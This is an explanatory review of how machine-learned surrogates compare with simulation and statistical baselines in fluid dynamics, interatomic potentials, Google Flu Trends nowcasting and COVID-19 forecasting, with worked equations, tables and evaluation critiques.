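| Past a cylinder | 0.004 / 0.015 | 0.005 / 0.69 | 0.036 / 0.57 |
| Past a controlled cylinder | 0.28 / 1.09 | 0.07 / 1.02 | 0.08 / 0.82 |
| Past an airfoil | 0.40 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.71 |
| Around a structure that moves with the fluid | 0.38 / 1.17 | 0.19 / 1.53 | 0.11 / 0.74 |

In the cylinder results, the Fourier neural operator and GPhyT were almost equally accurate over the short stretch, but over the full run GPhyT's error was nearly 50 times as large. Across all datasets and amounts of training data, the error was larger over the full run than over the short stretch in 140 of 144 cases, and it typically doubled. In the worst case, after fine-tuning on 16 simulations, GPhyT's error exceeded a trillion.

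Unfamiliar flow speeds cannot be the only cause, because the error also grew on datasets whose test cases Park and colleagues had not chosen for extreme Reynolds numbers. On one of these, Walrus's error rose from 0.15 to 0.55. Pretraining still helped. In 21 of 24 full-run comparisons, at least one of the four pretrained models beat both of the smaller networks, although four models have more chances to win than two. Part of the problem may be easy to fix, because the training procedure for five of the six models picked the final version by its error on a single prediction, which is a poor guide to long runs.

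Other tests have gone better. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a model that receives a few solved examples with each new problem. Its error was 3.66% on new equations within the trained range of a key parameter and rose only moderately outside it. When the researchers replaced the examples with ones from a different equation of the same family, the error rose to 11.52%. The model was evidently using the examples to adjust to the new conditions, so it is useful only if someone can supply them.

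Training can also use the governing equation more directly. *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026) reports that physics-based pretraining, which needs no solved examples, reduced a Fourier neural operator's error on every tested kind of starting condition that differed from those in training. One kind had waves three times as high as those in training, but the equation and viscosity stayed the same, so this did not test the model in a new regime.

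Average scores can hide serious failures on unfamiliar shapes. Huang and Stuart trained a network on 4,000 car designs to predict surface air pressure. Its average error was 12 to 13.5%. A conventional simulation needed about half an hour on 256 processor cores to reach 12%, though the researchers measured the two errors against different reference simulations. The network's largest error was on a relatively tall car with strong pressure changes over the hood. A mistake like this could mislead a program that searches for the best design. Engineers cannot readily check the network's output against the flow equations because it predicts only the surface pressure.

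An airfoil's angle to the wind also changes the geometry of the flow. *Advectra* (2026) reports that its model had the lowest error of those compared at angles outside the training range. Its predictions ranked the cases in almost exactly the same order as the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.9975. That may be enough for an engineer making a first selection.

### Learned forces between atoms

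Simulations of materials, like those of protein folding, need the force on every atom at each step. The most trusted forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of how a material's electrons behave. A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for that calculation. It predicts the total energy E as a sum of contributions from the n atoms and derives the force on each atom from the energy:

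$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i,\qquad f_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

For each atom i at position $r_i$, a neural network calculates an energy contribution $E_i$ from the types and positions of nearby atoms. Training adjusts the network until its energies and forces match those from density functional theory (DFT).

Suppose two atoms d ångströms (Å) apart have an energy of 2(d − 1.5)² electronvolts (eV). There is no force between them at 1.5 Å, but at 1.6 Å the slope of the energy is 4 × 0.1, so a force of 0.4 eV/Å pulls them back together.

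Because a learned potential sums over local neighbourhoods, its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. The time for a standard DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of that number. Ten times as many atoms therefore take about ten times as long with the learned potential and 1,000 times as long with DFT. This scaling has made it possible to simulate millions of atoms with close to quantum accuracy. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) claims in its title that learned potentials can now run as fast as the much simpler force formulas researchers used before.

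### Materials that come out too soft

Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table, so researchers can apply them to a new material without further training. Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024). Most of the training data came from DFT calculations that let atoms settle into a stable arrangement, so it included few examples of atoms far from equilibrium.

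The researchers simulated 1,000 compounds at about 730 °C, took ten high-energy arrangements from each and compared the predicted forces with those from DFT. For each compound, they fitted a straight line to the predicted forces plotted against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted forces had the right strength on average. For each potential, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds, so the predicted forces were usually too weak and the predicted materials too soft.

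The same bias appeared in other tests. The potentials mostly underestimated the energy of surfaces and defects, and in over 90% of 229 materials they made the atoms vibrate too slowly. They also underestimated most of the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal. The average error was 0.30 eV for the best potential and 0.49 eV for the worst. This matters for battery research because the rate at which ions cross a barrier B depends on it exponentially:

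$$\text{rate}\propto e^{-B/k_BT}$$

At room temperature, $k_BT$ is about 0.026 eV, so a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the ions appear to move about 100,000 times too fast.

Much of the softening was easy to correct because the errors ran in the same direction, as they did in AIFS's hurricane forecasts. If a potential gives 86% of the true force, multiplying its energy by 1/0.86, or 1.16, fixes the forces too. Deng and colleagues tried this with CHGNet on a lithium compound, using DFT forces from a single high-energy arrangement to find the multiplier. They also retrained the whole network on ten arrangements:

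| CHGNet version | Slope (ideal: 1) | Average force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.859 | 0.190 |
| One multiplier, from one arrangement | 0.965 | 0.166 |
| All weights retrained on ten arrangements | Not reported | 0.125 |

The single multiplier removed about three-quarters of the softening but only an eighth of the average force error. Retraining on ten arrangements removed about a third of that error. The test arrangements came from the same compound as the new training data, so the experiment does not show that one correction would work for other materials.

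### What newer potentials achieve

By 2026 the best potentials showed little softening. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that its largest models predicted 98% of the DFT force strength in high-energy structures, compared with 86% for a small model of the same kind. Broader training data helped, but model size mattered more, which surprised the researchers. Training data concentrated near equilibrium therefore only partly explain softening. *MatRIS* (2026) also describes a potential that stayed accurate on this test even when trained mostly on structures near equilibrium.

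The 98% ratio comes from one benchmark, and individual forces can be off by more than 2% because forces that are too strong can offset others that are too weak. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) warns that training on data near equilibrium also reduces accuracy when a material is under pressure.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these models. Shuang et al. (2025), in *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, are optimistic about using them for defects in metals and alloys. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) is more cautious, noting that nobody fully understands how well universal potentials reproduce the energy far from equilibrium.

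Some errors come from the DFT data. In older datasets, researchers applied a correction to only some chemical compositions, which created artificial jumps in energy between similar materials. A smooth network has difficulty fitting these jumps, and a network that did fit them would reproduce an error. Newer datasets such as MatPES use the same settings throughout.

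## Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, how much flu there was in the United States that week. Forecasters call an estimate of the present a nowcast. Like a surrogate, the service gave early estimates of figures that a slower system would report later, but that system was a network of doctors' offices rather than a simulation.

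Flu Trends was a proxy for official surveillance data, and *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes using it to fill in for official figures that were not yet out. It did not calculate how infection spreads from person to person, as mechanistic simulations do, including many of those that researchers built for COVID-19, and it never replaced such simulations. Its failures are therefore weak evidence on whether learned models can beat simulation, but better evidence on what happens when the link between a signal and its target changes.

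### From searches to a flu estimate

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate a weekly percentage published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Doctors' offices and other providers report how many of their patients have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. CDC divides this by the total number of visits and publishes the result one to two weeks later. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) cautions that flu-like illness does not necessarily track infections with the influenza virus. The searches were therefore a proxy for flu-like illness, which was itself a proxy for infection.

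Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They calculated each query's share of all searches in a region, week by week, and fitted the equation

$$\mathrm{logit}(P)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(Q)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

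Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of searches, β₀ and β₁ are constants chosen to fit the data, and ε is the error. Testing every query separately in nine regions took 450 million fits.

The researchers ranked the queries by how well they matched flu data from weeks left out of the fitting, then added up the best ones. Combining the top 45 worked best, and all of them concerned flu or related topics such as remedies, symptoms and complications. Of the next 55 queries, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", sharply reduced performance.

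For the final model, Q was the combined share of the 45 queries. The researchers fitted one equation to 1,152 data points from 128 weeks in nine regions, then tested it on 42 later, previously unused weeks. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures, and the lowest in any region was 0.92.

With invented constants of β₀ = 4 and β₁ = 1, the model estimates that 2.7% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness when flu-related queries make up 0.05% of searches, and 5.2% when they make up 0.1%. The equation does not distinguish searches by sick people from searches by worried ones. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people or a drug recall could cause a false alarm, and that the system was not a replacement for traditional surveillance.

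### The missed wave of 2009

The 42 test weeks covered another ordinary winter flu season. When a new H1N1 flu virus began a pandemic in spring 2009, the model underestimated flu-like illness, though its designers had most feared overestimates. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness reached 2.7% of doctor visits in the first wave, while the Flu Trends estimate peaked at 1.5%. From May to August, the estimates stayed below the normal level for the season. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits at the peak, while the highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

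*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) traced much of the error to changes in what people searched for. Queries about flu complications, including the common misspelling "pnumonia", supplied 42% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the amount of illness, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures. The season may also have mattered, since people may describe the same illness differently in summer. People with mild symptoms also seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which may have changed the figures the model was meant to predict. This was concept shift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts.

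Google released a revised model on 24 September 2009. It used about 160 queries, and most of its search volume came from searches about flu symptoms rather than complications. Cook and colleagues report that its correlation with the official figures for the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original model. Google had fitted the revised model to data from that wave, so the second wave, in autumn, was a fairer test. The revised model's correlation for that wave was 0.985, and its estimated national peak of 7.1% was close to the official 7.7%.

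### The overestimate of 2012–13

The revised model instead overestimated flu. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, three weeks after the official peak of 6.1%. Olson and colleagues also added up the illness above the normal seasonal level over the whole epidemic, and the Flu Trends total was 2.7 times too high.

The estimates still correlated strongly with official figures, with an R² of 0.90. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates of 2, 4 and 6% correlate perfectly with true values of 1, 2 and 3%. Hospitals using the service to plan for a surge of patients would also need accurate estimates of its size.

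Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. It offered selected research teams access to its search data instead. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) reports that the company never gave a reason for ending the service.

### Chance correlations and a changing search engine

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and three colleagues argued that these errors were largely avoidable. One of their criticisms was that Google searched 50 million candidate queries for matches to only 1,152 data points, so some queries would match past flu levels by coincidence and then fail to predict future ones.

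A rough calculation shows how strong such coincidences can be. Suppose that none of the 50 million queries had any connection with flu. Over n independent weeks, the best of them would still be expected to reach a correlation of about

$$r\approx\tanh\left(\frac{5.5}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

If the 128 weeks were independent, luck alone could produce a correlation of 0.46. But flu levels change slowly and follow a similar course every winter, so the weeks are far from independent. If they held only as much information as 20 independent weeks, luck could produce a correlation of 0.87.

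Ginsberg and colleagues had reduced this risk by favouring queries that matched the official data in all nine regions, because an unrelated query is much less likely to do so by chance. This gave little protection against queries that rise every winter across the whole country, such as searches about basketball. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the original model detected winter as well as flu, which would explain why it missed an epidemic that began in spring.

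In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) used a public Google tool to find the search queries that best matched flu levels. When they used data up to March 2009, the results included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When they added data from the pandemic, most of the queries were about flu.

The revised Flu Trends model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Chance correlations do not explain such a long run of overestimates, and the most common explanation, news coverage of a bad flu season, applied only to 2012–13. Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a likelier cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, so someone looking up flu might be led to search for flu treatments as well. In early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people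 who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without anyone else falling ill, causing the model to overestimate flu.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the full list of queries, so outside researchers could not check which ones caused the errors.

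### Last week's figure as a benchmark

Lazer and colleagues also criticised Google for neglecting information that was already available. Official figures arrive late, but flu levels usually change little in a week or two, so old figures are a good guide to the present. The researchers compared Flu Trends with a simple statistical model based on past CDC data and the time of year, and with a model that used both sources:

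| Source of the estimate | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Past CDC data | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Combining Flu Trends with CDC data gave less than half the error of Flu Trends alone. The error was also about a quarter lower than with the CDC data alone, so the searches contained information that the official figures lacked.

An even simpler benchmark, with no constants to fit, predicts that each week's percentage will equal the previous week's. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), this rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points from March 2007 to August 2015, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends.

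The comparison uses CDC's final figures, which slightly favours the rule because CDC often revises its first ones. With first-release figures, where available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule also can't be applied until Friday, when CDC publishes the previous week's percentage, while Flu Trends updated its estimate daily.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues see the result as a case for simple rules in unstable conditions. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the economist Jennifer Castle agrees that forecasters should routinely test complex models against simple ones, but argues that the rule's main strength is that it adapts quickly. It bases each week's forecast on the latest figure, whereas Flu Trends kept the same equation for years at a time.

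### What searches could still add

ARGO, the model that Yang and colleagues proposed, is good evidence for Castle's view, since it is both complicated and adaptable. It combines the past 52 weeks of CDC data with 100 search terms:

$$y_t=\mu+\left(\alpha_1y_{t-1}+\dots+\alpha_{52}y_{t-52}\right)+\left(\beta_1X_{1,t}+\dots+\beta_{100}X_{100,t}\right)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here, y is the logit of the CDC percentage in week t, and X is the logarithm of the search volume for term i. The program refits the constants every week to the most recent two years of data, so it can drop a search term whose meaning has drifted.

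Two years contain only 104 weeks, too few to determine 153 constants by ordinary fitting. The program therefore minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sizes of the α and β values. The penalty sets most of them to exactly zero. ARGO used an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week.

Yang and colleagues tested it on data from 2009 to 2015. The following errors are relative to those of repeating the previous week's figure, so a value below 1 beats that rule:

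| Model | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 | 2014–15 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.78 | 5.03 | 0.77 | 1.83 |
| Last three weeks of CDC data | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Flu Trends and last three weeks of CDC data | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ARGO | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The 2009 result overstates Flu Trends' accuracy, because the estimates come at least partly from a model fitted to that outbreak. In 2014–15, however, the last version of Flu Trends was more accurate than a rule that repeats the previous week's official figure. Search data also show changes better. Over the whole period, week-to-week changes in the Flu Trends estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the official percentage, compared with 0.44 for the rule. The rule is always a week late when an epidemic starts or peaks, which is when officials most need a warning.

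ARGO made errors at the same difficult moments as Flu Trends but recovered faster. It underestimated flu when the 2009 pandemic began, because data from past seasons lowered its estimate, and corrected this the following week by giving more weight to searches. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends. Yang and colleagues accept that a sudden change in the search engine could still make its estimates wrong. They designed ARGO after Flu Trends' failures were known, so its results for those years are less convincing than a live test would be.

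Other researchers found similar benefits from combining searches with official data. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Flu Trends to a regularly updated model of past flu levels reduced average error by 16 to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used.

Kandula and Shaman argue that critics judged Flu Trends against a goal its designers never set, since they had offered it as a supplement to surveillance. They corrected its estimates with a model that used the previous three weeks of CDC and Flu Trends data. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% in four ordinary seasons. In 2012–13 the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62, which was still nearly three times the average for the other seasons. Adding the corrected estimates to a statistical model that forecast flu one to four weeks ahead reduced that model's squared error by about a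 fifth.

These tests also used past seasons. But Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based nowcasts later made no large errors in the winters of 2017–18 and 2018–19, although both had unusually large and long flu outbreaks.

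## Forecasting COVID-19

Google Flu Trends estimated current flu levels, but when COVID-19 spread in early 2020, hospitals needed to know how many patients to expect weeks ahead, and forecasters had no past seasons of the disease to learn from. They tried simulations of contagion, curves fitted to deaths, and machine learning. No approach clearly outperformed the others, and most forecasts were least accurate when the epidemic changed quickly.

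### Simulating contagion

A mechanistic model of an epidemic calculates how infection passes from person to person, much as a weather simulation calculates how air moves. Its equations are much less certain, though, because they approximate human behaviour. The simplest kind goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick. It divides a population of N people into three compartments, the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

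$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

Here β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 infected residents, β is 2 per week and γ is 1 per week. In steps of one week, the model gives:

| Week | Susceptible | Infected | People each infected person goes on to infect |
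|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 932 | 38 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 737 | 123 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 354 | 202 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 151 | 60 | 0.30 |

Infections peak in week 6, once fewer than half of the residents are still susceptible. The model can therefore predict a peak before the data show any slowdown, but it needs an accurate β. If the true value were 1.8, a model using 2 would overestimate infections almost threefold after ten weeks of unchecked growth.

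β also falls when people avoid each other. Many early models left this out and implied that 25 to 70% of the population would catch the virus, with millions of deaths in the United States. In Wuhan, which locked down in January 2020, confirmed infections had reached less than 0.5% of the population by the time the outbreak there subsided in March.

Curve fitting does not require an estimate of β. It assumes that an outbreak will follow a curve of a certain shape and extends that curve into the future. Machine learning models can learn more complicated patterns, but they also depend on the next outbreak resembling past ones.

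### The IHME model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, chose curve fitting for its first model, released in March 2020. The model assumed that total deaths in each place would follow an S-shaped curve. Daily deaths d then form a bell curve around a peak at time m:

$$d(t)=d_{\max}\,e^{-k^2(t-m)^2}$$

where k sets how quickly deaths rise and fall. The curve is symmetrical, so the decline must mirror the rise. If daily deaths climb from 100 to a peak of 800 in two weeks, the formula puts them back at 100 two weeks after the peak and at 0.2 after four weeks. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* points out that this approach has trouble with slow declines and resurgences.

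IHME fitted curves to deaths in US states and in regions abroad. Only Wuhan's outbreak had ended, so its lockdown strongly influenced the model's estimate of the effect of social distancing elsewhere. The model predicted 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106, and fewer than ten deaths a day by early June. The forecast assumed that every state would adopt strict measures within a week and keep them in place. About 150,000 people had died by late July, which was within the interval, but hundreds a day were still dying in early June.

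The short-range forecasts were easier to check. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared IHME's 95% intervals for each state's next-day deaths with the number reported. At first, the intervals contained the reported number in only 24 to 49% of states. That share rose in April as IHME widened the intervals, but after a revision in May it was 45% or less in most checks.

Other groups' forecasts were also poor. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) evaluated four models of daily deaths in New York State, including IHME's, and found that only 10.2% of their predictions came within 10% of the reported number. No model was clearly better than the others. IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds were also highly inaccurate until early May, after the wave had begun to recede.

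*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) warned policymakers against the model's appearance of certainty. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* defends the model as a conditional projection of what would happen if distancing continued, which it argues the public mistook for a forecast. This defence is reasonable for the four-month totals, but it does not explain the next-day errors. Most of the people who die tomorrow caught the virus weeks ago, so a change in distancing today cannot affect them.

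IHME later moved to IHME-SEIR, a compartmental model that simulates transmission and includes a group of exposed people who are not yet infectious. It predicted deaths better than a simple baseline, but its 95% intervals were still too narrow, containing only 59% of outcomes.

### The Forecast Hub

The figures for IHME-SEIR come from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. Research groups submitted forecasts every week, before anyone knew the outcomes. By May 2022 the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

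For deaths, each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which form a median and 11 intervals around it. The Hub scored an interval from l to u, meant to contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, as follows:

$$\mathrm{IS}=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u)$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of all a forecast's intervals with the error of its median, and lower scores are better. If a 50% interval runs from 100 to 140 deaths and 160 people die, the interval scores 40 for its width plus 4 × 20 for the miss, or 120. A 50% interval from 80 to 180 scores 100. If 130 people had died, the narrow interval would have scored 40 and the wide one 100.

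The Hub's baseline predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past weekly changes. Its ensemble combined all eligible submissions, from July 2020 by taking the median at each quantile. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. These are some of the results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead:

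| Model | Type | WIS relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Deep learning | 0.75 | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic | 0.77 | 71% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | Mechanistic | 0.79 | 59% |
| DeepGLEAM | Mechanistic and deep learning | 0.83 | 91% |
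| Baseline | Last week's figure | 1.00 | 88% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Statistical | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Mechanistic | 1.37 | 31% |

The best and worst single models in the table were both mechanistic. Cramer and colleagues found both mechanistic and mostly statistical models among the top performers. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of simulating transmission, because the teams also differed in their data, their tuning and how they estimated uncertainty.

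The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its predictions, but it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. Its strength was avoiding large mistakes, which matters more than occasionally being the best to a health department that cannot know in advance which team will be right in a given week.

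Forecast errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. The two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large at 20 weeks as at one, partly because their models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again. Over the first month, the baseline's accuracy fell faster than that of the better models. Eleven models beat its average score at one week, and 19 did at four weeks.

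### When case forecasts broke down

COVID-19 deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people usually tested positive before they died, so recent case counts helped to predict deaths a few weeks later. Cases had no comparable early signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline at state level.

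Forecasts were least reliable at the start of new waves, when they would have been most useful. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. The worst results came at the start of the Omicron wave in December 2021, the month the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every lead time.

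Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. The baseline always predicted a flat trend, so it made the same errors, but it still outscored most teams in these periods because its prediction intervals were wider.

LNQ-ens1 made the most accurate case forecasts and beat the Hub ensemble on most measures. It combined three machine learning models, whose weights the team adjusted by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record is not evidence that machine learning could have predicted them.

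Cramer and colleagues note that scoring only the turning points would recreate the forecaster's dilemma, by rewarding models that constantly predict surges.

### Why turning points are hard

A new variant can spread for weeks before it affects the total. Suppose a state has 10,000 cases a week, 1% of them from a new variant. Cases of the old variant fall by 10% a week and cases of the new one grow by 35%:

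| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6,495 | 332 | 6,828 |
| 8 | 4,262 | 1,103 | 5,365 |
| 12 | 2,796 | 3,664 | 6,460 |

Total cases fall until week 9 and then rise. A model fitted only to these totals would predict a continued decline. A mechanistic model could predict the rise, but only if someone had sequenced enough samples to detect the variant and estimate its growth. Sequencing data could help a statistical model in the same way.

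The data also changed. Health departments reported some cases late, revised earlier figures and sometimes added a large backlog on a single day. Home testing reduced the share of infections included in official counts. When reported cases dropped suddenly, forecasters could not always tell whether fewer people were ill or fewer results had arrived.

People see fewer friends when hospitals fill up and go out again when cases fall, and governments tighten and relax restrictions. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* describes this two-way influence between the disease, policy and behaviour. Yet only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

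A published forecast can itself change behaviour. Suppose that 3,000 people would need hospital care next month if nobody reacted, and that each admission in the forecast F makes people careful enough to prevent half an admission. The actual number y is then

$$y=3000-0.5F$$

If officials publish a forecast of 3,000 admissions, people react strongly and only 1,500 need care, so the forecast looks alarmist. If they publish 1,500, people relax and 2,250 need care. If they publish 2,000, the forecast comes true. The forecast of 3,000 is the least accurate of the three, but it leads to the fewest admissions. To find the accurate forecast, the forecaster must know how people will respond, which past case counts alone may not reveal.

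When a forecast influences policy, sometimes no single number can be right. Suppose a governor will close bars only if the forecast is above 2,000 hospital admissions. Closing them would hold admissions to 1,000 and leaving them open would lead to 3,000, so any forecast above 2,000 would be too high and any other would be too low. The forecaster can still publish a conditional projection for each decision. The Hub asked teams for unconditional forecasts that allowed for all possible changes, but most models depended on assumptions about policy and behaviour.

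The difference between predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action matters much more in an epidemic than in weather forecasting. Weather forecasters rarely face this problem, because a warning does not change the storm.

### Language models and simulated outbreaks

Older forecasting models could not easily use policy announcements and reports of new variants, which often appear as text. PandemicLLM, a language model adapted for forecasting, combines such text with genetic surveillance data and recent case and hospital figures. According to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), the model predicts a category for the hospitalization trend one and three weeks ahead instead of an exact number. In principle, it could respond to a newly reported variant before hospital admissions rise.

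Gong, Zheng and Gu (2025) adapted a language model to infection and travel data in *EpiLLM*, and report that it clearly beat existing methods on COVID-19 datasets. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address changing conditions more directly with *EpiEvolve*, which keeps the language model's weights fixed but stores the outcomes of its past forecasts and uses them to adjust later ones. They tested it week by week on periods dominated by five different variants.

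These tests used past outbreaks, which is a particular problem for language models. Training text written after 2021 may include descriptions of the Omicron wave, so a model could appear to predict events covered in that text. The benefit for live forecasting is uncertain even for models built for numerical data. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), which compares 17 deep learning models, calls the role of large pretrained models in operational forecasting unclear.

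Simulations can provide training data on kinds of outbreaks missing from the historical record. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a network that is trained on many simulated diseases before it is trained on real data, and *Reservoir* (2026) offers a large set of simulated outbreaks for the same purpose. The simulations could include fast-spreading variants and sudden lockdowns that have not yet occurred. But if the simulated people never react to the epidemic, the network won't learn from the simulations how such reactions affect its spread.

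*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) compares a mechanistic model with a neural network trained to follow similar equations, and illustrates the risk of relying on equations that are only roughly right. The mechanistic model was better at forecasting simulated epidemics, which followed the same kind of equations as the models. The network was better at forecasting the real epidemic, which may not have followed them. The researchers suggest that the network's flexibility helped where the data departed from the equations. Similarly, a plain network did better than a physics-based one on a real machine with unmodelled effects.

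### AI-written models in retrospect and in real time

Google researchers had an AI system write the forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, runs it and receives a score, while a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. For COVID-19, the score was the weighted interval score (WIS), and the system could draw on published ideas or combine existing models.

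In a retrospective test on US hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, the system's forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the Hub ensemble. Fourteen of its models beat the ensemble. However, the researchers used data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the Hub's teams had only the first figures available each week.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed how much this mattered. If a state first reports 50 admissions and later corrects the number to 100, a live forecast starts from 50 and a retrospective one from 100. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure had changed after the forecast date:

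| Later change in the latest figure | Google's average WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

Google's advantage disappeared where the figures had hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week, those with the largest corrections, accounted for 20% of the overall difference. Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of the 11% gain to the revised data. The 8% gain in the group with changes of 1 to 5% is harder to explain this way, although states may also have corrected figures from earlier weeks. Even without the gain, a largely automated system matched an ensemble of expert teams.

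Martinson, Brenner and colleagues then submitted forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 season, before the outcomes were available (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). The flu forecasts went to FluSight, the CDC's forecasting challenge. This version of the system combined many AI-written models instead of choosing one. It consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

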